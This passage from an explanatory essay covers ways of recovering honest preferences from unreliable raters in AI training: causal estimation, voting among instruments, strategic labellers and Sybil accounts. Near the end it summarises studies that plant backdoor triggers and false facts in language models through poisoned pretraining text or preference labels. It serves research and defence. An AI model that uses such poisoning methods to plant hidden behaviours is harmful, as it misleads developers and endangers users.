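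The outcome was a yes-or-no measure of unaided breathing by day 28, recorded as 1 for 16.8% of survivors with smaller volumes and 21.3% with traditional ones. The 21.3% describes always-survivors only, but the 16.8% comes from a mixture in which 13.6% are patients whom the smaller volumes saved, and nobody knows which ones they are. This is the problem of the dishonest raters under contaminated sampling, with λ equal to 13.6%, so Horowitz and Manski's formula applies. The formula puts the always-survivors' figure with smaller volumes between 3.7% and 19.4%, so the effect on them is between −17.6 and −1.9 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error widens this to between −26.7 and +3.9.

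### An effect on a group of unknown size

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification*, identify an effect for a group without identifying even the group's size. They study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people that offered places at random. Some people who got an offer never trained, and some who got none trained elsewhere. Earnings are also undefined for anyone without a job. They therefore aim to estimate the effect of training on the earnings of compliers who would have a job whether or not they trained.

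Liu and colleagues' figures for the third year imply that about 90% of compliers would have a job with training and 83% without it. The share who would have one either way could be anything from 73% to 83%. It would be 83% if everyone who would have a job without training would also have one with it, but Liu and colleagues reject that assumption because training may raise people's wage expectations.

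Compliers who have jobs after training include people who would have worked anyway and people who work only because they trained. The calculation for compliers gives the average earnings of the two groups combined. Liu and colleagues assume that both groups earn the same on average after training, which they call principal ignorability. If so, the combined average is also each group's average, whatever the groups' sizes. A corresponding assumption about people who would have jobs without training gives the average earnings to compare this with. The researchers estimate that training raised weekly earnings by 18.5% in the third year for compliers who would have worked either way.

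These estimates depend almost entirely on principal ignorability, an assumption that no data can test. It is also doubtful in this case, since people who find a job only with the help of training may well earn less than people who would have found one anyway. Liu and colleagues ran simulations that violated the assumption. In one, the bias was about 0.14 with 500 people and 0.15 with 8,000, and with 8,000 the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 66% of the time.

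### Whether such effects are worth knowing

Several prominent researchers doubt that anyone should care about these groups. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE", meaning the local average treatment effect. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causality, complained that researchers wanted the effect on everyone, couldn't identify it, and turned to compliers instead. He wrote that most of them do not say whether they study compliers because they find them interesting or only because it is convenient.

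Imbens accepts that the choice of group is almost an accident, since nobody set out to study people who get vaccinated only if their doctor receives a letter. He defends the estimate as the best available in a bad situation, and compares it to a drug trial that recruited only men. A researcher who wanted the effect on everyone should still report the result for men and be clear about its limits. Imbens admits that compliers are a slightly worse case, because doctors can't identify them as they can identify men.

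He also recommends reporting the range for the whole population next to the estimate for compliers. In the flu trial, that range runs from a 24-point reduction in hospital visits to a 64-point increase. Reported alone, the range would hide any evidence that the vaccine helped some of the patients.

How much the estimate matters depends on the decision. If a health service sent the same letter to more doctors, it would change the behaviour of compliers, so the effect on them is relevant. However, comparing patients whose doctors were sent the letter with patients whose doctors were not already gives the overall benefit. A government considering compulsory vaccination needs to know the effect on never-takers, but no never-taker was vaccinated in the trial. Liu and colleagues similarly say that their own result cannot be used to predict what would happen if training were compulsory.

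An average over everybody can also hide an effect on some of them. *Transportability of Principal Causal Effects* (Clark, Rott and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of extra support for patients who use health services heavily. The support had no apparent effect on average, but a later analysis found clear effects among patients who were likely to engage with it.

Effects on always-survivors are harder to defend than effects on compliers. In *Conditional Separable Effects* (2020), Stensrud, Robins and colleagues object that nobody can observe who is an always-survivor, that the group may be highly unusual or even empty, and that identifying the effect takes assumptions no experiment could refute. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen similarly objected to studying a vaccine's effect on people who would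 catch HIV with or without it, because nobody knows who those people are, in the trial or in the next population. He found compliers less troubling, at least where the control group cannot get the treatment. Devan Mehrotra, who had used a principal stratum in the primary analysis of a major trial, defended the approach.

Stensrud and colleagues propose changing the question so that researchers can observe the group. Their method splits a treatment into a part that affects survival and a part that affects only the outcome of interest. In their example, a chemotherapy drug kills cancer cells and also causes nausea by binding to receptors in the brain. Chemists might be able to modify the drug so that it still kills the cells but no longer binds to the receptors. If the nausea has no effect on survival, the same patients would survive on either version. Researchers could then identify the survivors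 on each version and compare their quality of life.

This is called a conditional separable effect. A trial of the two versions could refute the key condition by showing different survival rates. Equal rates would not prove it, because nausea might kill some patients and save as many others. The method also requires a treatment that somebody can plausibly split. If there isn't one, Stensrud and colleagues doubt that the original question about survivors has a meaningful answer.

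### Spot checks as an assignment

A developer can randomise many of its raters' working conditions. Suppose it warns a random half of them that it will check whether they have read both replies, and its software can detect who has read them. The warning corresponds to the letter, and reading both replies corresponds to the vaccine. The figures below are percentages of all the raters in each half. They match the 60% example when there are no checks.

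| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read both replies | 40% | 70% |
| Read both and chose A | 30% | 42% |
| Did not read both and chose A | 30% | 15% |
| Chose A in total | 60% | 57% |

If the three assumptions hold, 40% of raters always read, 30% read only when checked (the compliers) and 30% never read. Three quarters of those who always read favour A. The share of raters who read and choose A is 12 points higher in the second column, and the compliers account for that increase. Since they make up 30% of raters, 40% of them choose A. Most of them therefore prefer B once they have read the replies, although the developer cannot tell which raters they are.

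If all the raters read both replies, the share choosing A could still be anywhere from 42% to 72%, because nobody has seen what the 30% who never read the replies would choose.

The method needs software that records who read what. Without that record, the developer sees only the last row, which shows that the checks reduced the share for A by 3 points. Because compliers are at most 100% of the raters, the developer could conclude that reading lowers their support for A by at least 3 points, but not how many compliers there are or which reply most of them prefer.

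The other assumptions are harder to satisfy than in medicine. Bowden and colleagues consider the exclusion restriction highly plausible when neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the treatment, but a check works only if raters know about it. If raters expect the developer to compare their answers with its own, even those who would have read the replies anyway may choose whatever they think the developer likes. A safer check would ask about a detail in each reply and never mention which reply is better. Randomising the instructions is worse still, because new instructions can change the question that careful raters think they are answering. Higher pay raises fewer such problems, though grateful raters may also try to please the developer.

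There may also be defiers, because some conscientious people resent being checked and stop trying. Randomly assigning raters to a strict or a lenient reviewer has the same weakness as the example with two officials, because the lenient reviewer may be stricter about certain mistakes. Raters also talk to each other, so warning one half may change how the other half works.

### Why compliers need not be honest

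Even a perfect experiment would define the group by its response to checks, which is a poor guide to honesty.

| Rater | Reads without checks | Reads with checks | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscientious nurse | Yes | Yes | Always-taker |
| A company's agent who studies each reply to make false answers look plausible | Yes | Yes | Always-taker |
| A tired student who answers sincerely after reading | No | Yes | Complier |
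| A bribed contractor who reads only to pass the checks | No | Yes | Complier |
| A script | No | No | Never-taker |

The nurse and the agent are the same type, as are the student and the contractor. Compliers are identifiable as a group because they are defined by two actions, and researchers can observe each action in one half of a trial. None of the criteria of honesty discussed earlier has that form.

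A developer could define honest raters as those whose choice would not change for a small bonus. Suppose it offers some randomly chosen raters a bonus for choosing B, offers others the same bonus for choosing A, and offers the rest nothing. The share choosing A is 60% with no bonus, 30% with a bonus for B and 65% with a bonus for A. If a bonus never discourages anyone from choosing the reply it rewards, then 30% of raters choose A whatever the offer, 35% choose B whatever the offer, and the other 35% choose whichever reply earns the bonus. Among the raters whose choice doesn't depend on the bonus, 30 out of 65, or 46%, choose A, compared with 60% of all raters when no bonus is offered.

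This experiment needs only one anonymous answer from each rater and no record of who read what. The target, "what raters prefer if this bonus cannot change their answer", is well defined, and the data identify it. But it excludes an employee who takes the bonus as a sign of what the company wants and follows it in good faith, and it includes scripts and anyone a sponsor already pays more than the bonus. If a sponsor of B employs 10 of every 35 raters who always choose B, the remaining steadfast raters favour A by 30 to 25. The three observed percentages would be the same without the sponsor.

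The result may not apply to other raters either. Clark and colleagues show that compliers in a trial can differ from compliers elsewhere, and that researchers can carry an effect over to a new population only if they have recorded the characteristics that account for the relevant differences. A developer that ran the bonus experiment on its regular contractors would need to know how they differ from next year's recruits, including in how much it would cost to buy their answers.

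## Letting sources vote on which of them are valid

The calculation for compliers used a single letter or offer and assumed that it affected outcomes only through the treatment. Economists use the term "instrument" for a variable that shifts a treatment in this way. Researchers often have several candidate instruments and suspect that some are invalid, but don't know which. Statisticians have worked out when agreement among the candidates is enough to find the treatment's effect.

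*Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of measuring how education affects earnings. People who grow up near a college tend to study for longer, so economists have used distance from a college as an instrument. But living near a college may also give people access to job-preparation programmes and employers, which could raise their earnings directly. Medical researchers have the same worry when they use genetic variants as instruments, because many variants have more than one biological function.

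### Several estimates of one effect

Suppose that a one-unit change in instrument j changes the treatment by xⱼ and the outcome by yⱼ. If θ is the effect of one unit of treatment, then

yⱼ = θxⱼ + eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the part of the change in the outcome that doesn't come from the treatment. It may be a direct effect of the instrument, or it may reflect a hidden factor related to both the instrument and the outcome. Dividing by xⱼ gives the estimate from instrument j:

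yⱼ/xⱼ = θ + bⱼ, where bⱼ = eⱼ/xⱼ.

The bias bⱼ is zero if the instrument is valid. With unlimited data, researchers would know every xⱼ and yⱼ exactly. But p instruments would still give only p equations for p + 1 unknowns, θ and the p values of eⱼ, as Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*. Without a further assumption, θ could take any value.

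The model also assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If it didn't, two valid instruments could give different estimates, because each would measure the effect on its own compliers.

### The majority and plurality rules

The majority rule assumes that more than half of the instruments are valid, but researchers don't need to know which ones. Suppose two different values of θ both fit the data, and each makes more than half of the instruments valid. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so at least one instrument would be valid under both values. Its estimate would then have to equal two different values, which is impossible.

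The plurality rule makes the weaker assumption that the valid instruments outnumber each group of invalid ones that share the same bias. The valid instruments all give the estimate θ, so θ is the most common estimate.

The table shows what each rule implies for four sets of five estimates when the true effect is 2. It also shows the median, a simple estimator that is correct whenever the majority rule holds.

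| Estimates | Majority rule | Plurality rule | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 5, 7, 9 | Cannot hold | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 5, 5, 7 | Cannot hold | Cannot hold | 5 |
| 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the estimates 2, 2, 5, 7 and 9, most of the instruments are invalid, but the invalid ones are wrong by different amounts, so the two valid ones still form the largest group. With 2, 2, 5, 5 and 7, the valid pair ties with an invalid pair, and neither rule gives an answer. With 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, three invalid instruments share a bias of 3, so a researcher who trusts either rule will conclude that the effect is 5, and more data will make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

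Guo and colleagues state that the effect is identified if and only if the plurality rule holds. *On the instrumental variable estimation with many weak and invalid instruments* (2022) shows that the same data can also fit an effect that violates the rule. If the estimates are 2, 2, 5, 7 and 9, the rule picks 2 as the effect, which makes three instruments invalid. An effect of 7 fits the data just as well, with biases of −5, −5, −2, 0 and 2, but makes four instruments invalid. The plurality rule amounts to choosing the explanation with the fewest invalid instruments, which makes sense if researchers picked their candidates carefully, though the data do not show whether they did.

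A more cautious researcher might assume only that at least two of the five instruments are valid. The effect is then 2 in the first two rows of the table, and either 2 or 5 in the others. In the last row, this answer is less precise than the one from the plurality rule, but it includes the truth.

### Counting votes in noisy data

In real data, even valid instruments give slightly different estimates. Guo and colleagues therefore developed two-stage hard thresholding, which uses cutoffs to decide whether a number is close enough to zero. It works as follows:

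1. Estimate how much each instrument shifts the treatment and the outcome. Drop any instrument whose effect on the treatment is not clearly different from zero. With 2,000 observations, the cutoff is about 3.9 standard errors.
2. Take one of the remaining instruments, j, and suppose that it is valid, so that θ equals yⱼ/xⱼ. Use this value to calculate eₖ for every other instrument k. If eₖ is close to zero, count a vote from j for k. The cutoff here is about 5.5 standard errors.
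3. Repeat this for every remaining instrument and add up the votes. Keep the instruments with votes from more than half of the others and themselves. If there are none, keep those with the most votes.
4. Estimate θ from the selected instruments together, adjusting for the rest.

If the estimates are 2, 2, 2, 5 and 7 and the noise is small, the instruments receive 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and the method keeps the first three. If the estimates are 2, 2, 5, 7 and 9, the votes are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so no instrument has a majority and the method keeps the two with the most votes.

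Guo and colleagues prove that, under the plurality rule, the method selects exactly the valid instruments once there is enough data. Its confidence interval is then as short as if the researchers had known which instruments were valid.

### Slightly invalid instruments

Voting can require a great deal of data to exclude slightly invalid instruments. In *Causal Inference with Invalid Instruments*, Guo (2021) simulated ten instruments for an effect of 1. Four were valid, two had a bias of 0.1, and the other four had larger biases, all different. With 2,000 observations, the method could reliably detect only biases of about 0.53 or more in the two slightly invalid instruments, so it often accepted both. By the paper's formula, separating them from the valid ones would take roughly 84,000 observations.

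If the method accepts these two with the four valid instruments, the average of the six estimates is about 1.033. The confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, because its formula assumes that the selection was correct. If the bias is as large as one standard error, a 95% interval contains the true effect only 83% of the time. With four times as much data, the standard error halves but the bias stays the same, so the interval contains the true effect only 48% of the time. In Guo's simulations, coverage also fell as the sample grew from 500 to 2,000.

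When the majority rule holds, Guo's searching method avoids selecting instruments at all. It counts how many instruments are compatible with each possible value of θ and keeps every value compatible with more than half of them. With ten instruments, an instrument is compatible with a value if its estimate is within about 2.8 standard errors of that value, a cutoff that allows for checking all ten at once. The true effect therefore passes at least 95% of the time in large samples. A slightly invalid instrument can raise the count for a wrong value, which may widen the interval, but it cannot lower the count for the true one.

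The resulting interval can be wide, so Guo adds a sampling step that redraws all the estimates 1,000 times from their estimated error distribution. At least one redraw is likely to fall very close to the values that unlimited data would give, so the method can search each redraw with a much stricter cutoff. Many redraws then produce no interval, because no value of θ is compatible with a majority of the sources. The final interval runs from the lowest to the highest value in the intervals from the remaining redraws.

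In an example with six valid instruments out of ten and a true effect of 1, the intervals were:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Searching | 0.914 to 1.112 |
| Searching and sampling | 0.955 to 1.060 |
| Knowing which instruments are valid | 0.983 to 1.052 |

If only the plurality rule holds, Guo first uses voting to remove the clearly invalid instruments, then searches among the rest. This requires a stricter form of the plurality rule, which counts invalid instruments as one group if their biases are too similar to tell apart. For example, suppose there are three valid instruments and three invalid ones with biases of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. With unlimited data, each invalid instrument forms its own group, so the valid group is the largest. In a small sample, the invalid instruments may count as one group of three and tie with the valid ones.

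Kang and colleagues describe another method for researchers willing to assume a minimum number of valid instruments. It computes an interval from each set of that size whose members agree, then combines the intervals. This method also doesn't depend on correctly selecting the valid instruments, but with 20 instruments and at least 11 assumed valid, there are 167,960 sets to check.

### What a test of the majority rule can detect

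If no value of θ is compatible with more than half of the instruments, the searching interval is empty, which is evidence that the majority rule is false. *Causal Inference for Nonlinear Outcome Models with Possibly Invalid Instrumental Variables* (Li and Guo, 2022) extends the majority rule to outcomes such as whether a family owns its home, and proposes a similar check based on votes. If the rule holds, more than half of the instruments should each receive more than half of the votes.

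This check would reject the majority rule for the estimates 2, 2, 5, 7 and 9, where no instrument gets more than two votes. But it would accept the rule for 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, because the three invalid instruments vote for each other. Li and Guo describe the check as partial because it can detect that no majority agrees, but not that the majority is wrong.

### Several treatments at once

*Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* (Mei, Fan and Guo, 2026) extends these rules to several treatments. With two treatments, one instrument gives an equation instead of a single estimate. The pairs of effects that satisfy the equation form a line on a graph, and the instrument in effect votes for every pair on that line.

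A majority of valid instruments may then not be enough. Suppose the true effects are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1, and there are five instruments:

- Three valid ones give θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 2.
- Two invalid ones give θ₁ + θ₂ = 4 and θ₂ − θ₁ = 2.

The true pair (1, 1) gets three votes. The pair (1, 3) also gets three, because it satisfies θ₁ = 1 and both invalid equations, so the data are not enough to identify the true pair.

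Mei and colleagues' generalised plurality rule requires the true effects to get more votes than any other combination of effects. For m instruments and k treatments, this is guaranteed if more than (m + k − 1)/2 of the instruments are valid and any k valid ones determine all the effects. With five instruments and two treatments, the guarantee requires at least four valid instruments.

Ties like the one above are rare unless someone arranges them. If the instruments' strengths and direct effects are random draws from continuous distributions, the chance that any false pair gets more than two votes is zero, so three valid instruments are enough. This result is more reassuring when the instruments are genes than when the sources are people who can choose their answers.

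Slightly invalid instruments also make voting's intervals unreliable. In a simulation with 5,000 observations, voting's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 60% of the time when one instrument had a direct effect of 0.05. Intervals from a new version of the sampling method contained it close to 95% of the time. Mei and colleagues also applied the new version to nine genetic variants that affect both LDL and HDL cholesterol. Its interval for LDL's effect on coronary artery disease ran from 0.168 to 0.776, compared with 0.254 to 0.618 from voting. Both intervals suggest that LDL raises the risk, and neither method found a clear effect of HDL.

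### Raters as voters

None of these papers discusses raters, so applying their results to feedback is an inference. Suppose rater j gives a score of θ + bⱼ, where θ is the score every honest rater would give and bⱼ is zero for honest raters. The majority and plurality rules then work as they do for instruments, provided that the honest raters agree on one quantity, apart from random error, and no equally large group of dishonest raters agrees on another.

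Both conditions are plausible for a question with one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose 100 raters count the factual errors in a long reply. The 25 honest raters all find seven, and the other 75 pick a number from 0 to 20 at random. About 29 raters then answer seven and about four give each other number, so seven is the most common answer even though only a quarter of the raters are honest.

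Collusion easily breaks the plurality rule. If 30 of the dishonest raters agree to answer "three", that answer gets about 32 votes and the correct one gets about 27. The result is the same if all 30 rely on one chatbot that finds three errors.

The majority rule is safer against collusion, because dishonest raters who make up less than half the total cannot win however well they coordinate. The cross-checks in Everitt and colleagues' model of corrupted rewards use the same logic. A developer might reasonably assume an honest majority among raters it has selected and vetted. The plurality rule better suits an open crowd whose main fault is carelessness, as long as the careless raters make different mistakes.

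The plurality rule offers no advantage when there are only two answers, because all the raters who are wrong give the same answer. In the 60% example, both rules would choose A and treat the 40% who chose B as dishonest. This is correct if the honest raters are a majority and all agree, but the example was difficult because they might disagree.

The plurality rule can fail when most raters are honest but disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters score a reply's tone honestly, with 20 giving it 50, 20 giving it 60 and 20 giving it 70. A sponsor pays another 25 to give it 90, and the remaining 15 answer at random. The sponsor's raters are the largest group, so the rule selects 90. Checking for a majority would show that no score has one, but not which raters the sponsor had paid. Even if all 100 raters were honest, a 40, 30 and 30 split between three scores would lead the plurality rule to treat 60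 of them as invalid.

Asking for an overall score makes agreement harder to use, for the same reason that having several treatments does. Suppose honest raters all score replies with the same weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, but each rater scores only one reply. Each score fits a line of possible weights. If three of five raters are honest, a false pair of weights could therefore fit as many scores as the true pair, and the developer would need at least four honest raters to be sure of finding the true pair.

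A sponsor could also tell its raters to add two points instead of 20. These raters would then resemble slightly invalid instruments, and voting might accept them as honest. The range found by searching would still usually include the true score if more than half of all the raters were honest and agreed with one another.

The biggest difference between genes and raters is that a gene's side effects don't depend on which rule a researcher uses. If dishonest raters learn that a developer follows the largest group, they have a reason to all give the same answer, and anyone who can open fake accounts can make their group as large as they need.

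## Sources that misreport strategically or multiply

The guarantees so far take the share of honest raters as given and assume that these raters say what they think, whatever the developer does with their answers. But people who know how a system learns from them, including some the developer wants to follow, can adjust their answers to get the result they want.

### Exaggerating a real preference

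Suppose two labellers, Ann and Ben, help decide whether a system gives everyone reply A or reply B. Ann prefers A by 1 point and Ben prefers B by 3, so a developer who adds up their preferences will choose B. But if Ann answers as though she prefers A by 5 points, the developer will choose A.

Ann can do this without giving any answer that looks false. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a 1-point preference for A picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a 5-point preference picks it 99% of the time. Ann only has to pick A every time, even on days when she leans towards B.

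A labeller's exaggeration can do a lot of damage even when the labeller gains almost nothing from it. If each person's less favoured reply is worth nothing to them, choosing B gives Ann and Ben an average of 1.5 points. If Ann's real preference for A were only 0.01 points, her exaggeration would get A chosen instead and reduce that average to 0.005.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, and show that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not. With one method, a single strategic labeller can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, this labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets their way by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody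 cares about.

### What strategyproofness costs

Strategyproof methods exist, but they ignore most of what labellers report. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that in their setting a strategyproof rule either always picks one fixed labeller's favourite or always chooses between the same two replies. Choosing among these rules by coin toss is also strategyproof. Suppose Ann and Ben value three replies as follows.

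| Reply | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Always following Ann gives X, always following Ben gives Z, and tossing a coin between them gives one or the other, so all three rules average 0.5. A rule that only ever chooses between two replies can give Y here if Y is one of them, but in another case both replies might be worthless. With k labellers who each have a favourite that is useless to the others, the compromise has an average almost k times that of any favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average, even with unlimited data.

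They propose a compromise that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate reward model for each labeller, with a weight for every feature of a reply, such as brevity.
2. Work out the range of weights that each labeller's answers support.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Since the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Choose the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable of those medians.

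Taking the median limits what a labeller can gain by exaggerating. If three labellers give brevity weights of −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third labeller claims a weight of 50. But the method requires that the system can vary each feature independently. If longer replies are always more thorough, a labeller might misreport their weight on length to get closer to the thoroughness they want.

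With d features and n answers from each labeller, the most anyone can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), and it is larger if that labeller's comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour poorly. The shortfall from the best average is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and another factor for coverage. Both terms can be made small, but the second one grows with the number of labellers unless each of them answers far more questions. With 100 labellers, the two terms are equal only when everyone gives a million answers.

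The first term also depends on the median labeller wanting roughly what the average labeller wants. In the earlier college-admissions example, the median user loses a point from seeing information about grants, although the average user gains 1.2. Recruiting more labellers would therefore only make the method more likely to hide the information.

### How anonymous training responds to each report

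The median method needs a record of who gave each answer, which ordinary training does not use. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how much influence each labeller has when the answers are anonymous. They assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the system meets the same mix of requests in training and in use. Under these assumptions, the fitted model benefits or harms each person, on average, exactly as much as a system that answers each request by copying the choice of a randomly picked labeller.

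If Ann and Ben each supply half the answers and both answer sincerely, Ann picks A 73% of the time and Ben picks it 5% of the time, so the model favours A 39% of the time. If Ann always picks A and Ben stays sincere, this rises to 52%. The more Ann exaggerates, the more she gains, so in the paper's model she has no best report. Ben has the same incentive, and if both exaggerate as much as possible, the result is an even split that doesn't reflect how much more Ben cares.

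Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it usually pushes the system further towards the higher-scoring reply. With τ = 0.1, as in the 60% example, Ann's exaggeration raises the system's use of A from about 1% to 72%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that anonymous training is strategyproof if every labeller always picks the reply they prefer, because nobody can exaggerate any further and reversing an answer only hurts the person who does it. When labellers are decisive but not perfectly consistent, the outcome is close to this case, and the difference shrinks exponentially as their preferences get stronger. However, the system then counts how many people prefer each reply and ignores how much they care. In the worst case, this loses almost all the benefit that the best system could provide. The loss was limited in four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation,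 food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

The same paper calculates how average welfare changes when a developer gives one source slightly more weight on one comparison. The change equals the difference between the source's answer and the model's current prediction, multiplied by how much that comparison matters to people's welfare. An answer that the model already predicts therefore changes nothing. Under ordinary training these effects average out to zero across all the sources, although some sources help and others do harm. A developer who could calculate the effects would know which sources to trust more, but how much a comparison matters depends on what people really want, and exaggerated reports distort any estimate of that.

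### One person with many accounts

All of these results also assume that each labeller is a different person. Suppose 900 honest people each have one account and an opponent has one too. The opponent then controls about 0.1% of the accounts. With 100 accounts it would control 10%, and with 900 it would control half. To reach a share λ against n honest accounts, the opponent needs

λn / (1 − λ)

accounts. The limits on dishonesty discussed earlier treat λ as a fact about the raters, but here the opponent chooses it. Extra accounts increase its weight in anonymous training, let it take over a median, and can make its answer the most common one under the plurality rule.

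John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, named this the Sybil attack in 2002, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He was studying networks in which computers protect a file by storing copies on several other computers. The copies give no protection if those computers are all one machine using several names.

Douceur asked how a computer could tell, without a central authority, that two names belong to different machines. The computer can give both a task at the same time, such as a hard calculation, and see whether both finish, but a machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the machine can reuse its power for each one and pass as any number of participants. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails, because enough false members can vouch for more. Douceur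 concluded that without a central authority, one machine can always pass as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination.

A developer can act as a central authority, so it has more options than Douceur's computers, but each has its own assumption.

| Defence | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Each person can get only one accepted identity and uses it personally | People sell or rent verified accounts |
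| A cost per account | The accounts cost more than the opponent would gain | The opponent is rich, or the cost drives away honest users |
| A limit on each account's influence | The number of false accounts is also limited | The opponent opens more accounts |
| A limit on groups of similar accounts | False accounts resemble each other more than honest ones do | Honest people agree, or the false accounts vary their answers |

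AlgorithmWatch found a black market in European accounts, which shows that the first assumption can fail in practice. Under the second, security depends on how much money an attacker is willing to spend. If an account costs £5, matching 900 honest raters costs £4,500, which might deter a prankster but not a company with a product to sell. Limits on influence work best with one of the first two defences, because even if each account can give at most 50 answers, 1,000 false accounts can still give 50,000.

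### What small amounts of poisoned data can do

An opponent may not need a large share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They planted documents intended to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This worked at every size with 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

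They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed. But the behaviours were simple, and more training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The researchers also did not test whether the effects of pretraining poison survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with smaller models that they trained to carry out computer tasks. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all the later training clean. In their most successful set-up, they gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each test prompt. It issued a harmful planted command at least once for 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. In a weaker set-up, reducing the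 poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005% cut the largest model's rate from 20% to 1.4%, though each of these figures comes from a single training run.

These results make guarantees stated as fractions less reassuring. A guarantee that holds if at most 0.1% of the training text is dishonest would allow about 155,000 planted documents for Souly and colleagues' largest model, more than 600 times as many as they needed. As datasets grow, a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller fraction, so the same percentage limit offers less protection.

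The fractions are accurate, but they describe the wrong set of data. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model learns how to respond to it almost entirely from poisoned text. Similarly, a 5% limit on dishonest answers overall allowed every answer to some comparisons to be dishonest. A useful limit would have to hold for each kind of request, including kinds the developer has not thought of.

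The poisoned fraction matters more when clean data contradict the poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that models' predictions of ordinary clean text worsened roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favouring one company over a competitor in the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. For a given poisoned fraction, the effect was roughly stable across model sizes. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, the opposite of the trend that Hu and colleagues found.

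Graf and colleagues also considered how one person running many automated accounts could use public comment sections to get such text into training data. In simulations, about 0.13% of web pages accepted comments and passed all the later filters.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that, in a simplified form of direct preference optimisation, an opponent must reverse a minimum number of preference labels to produce a chosen behaviour. This minimum is proportional to the total pull of the clean data away from that behaviour. Doubling the clean comparisons that oppose the behaviour would roughly double this pull, whereas unrelated comparisons add little. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned comparisons an opponent must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

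Experiments on feedback have mostly poisoned larger shares of the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured replies with a negative attitude to AI. After training, two models preferred the poisoned reply in 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, while their helpfulness scores improved. Smaller shares can be enough for narrower aims. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which poisoning 0.5% of preference data planted a hidden behaviour and reversing 0.3% of labels manipulated a model.

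Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies, and found that a few hundred votes could teach a 7-billion-parameter model false facts. When they put poisoned examples directly into the data, making up 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice trials, and its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. These datasets were small, so the experiments don't show what one user could achieve among millions of votes.

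### Paying for truthful answers

A developer could try to reward sources for reporting honestly. This is simple if someone can check the answers, but nobody can check a stranger's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to older schemes, known as peer prediction, that instead pay people based on how their answers compare with each other's.

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two labellers when they give the same answer. Suppose each labeller recognises the better of two replies 80% of the time, and either reply is equally likely to be better. If one labeller answers truthfully, the other will agree 68% of the time by answering truthfully and 32% of the time by lying. Truthfulness is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But if both always choose the first reply, they agree every time without reading anything.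 This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the answers don't depend on which reply is better.

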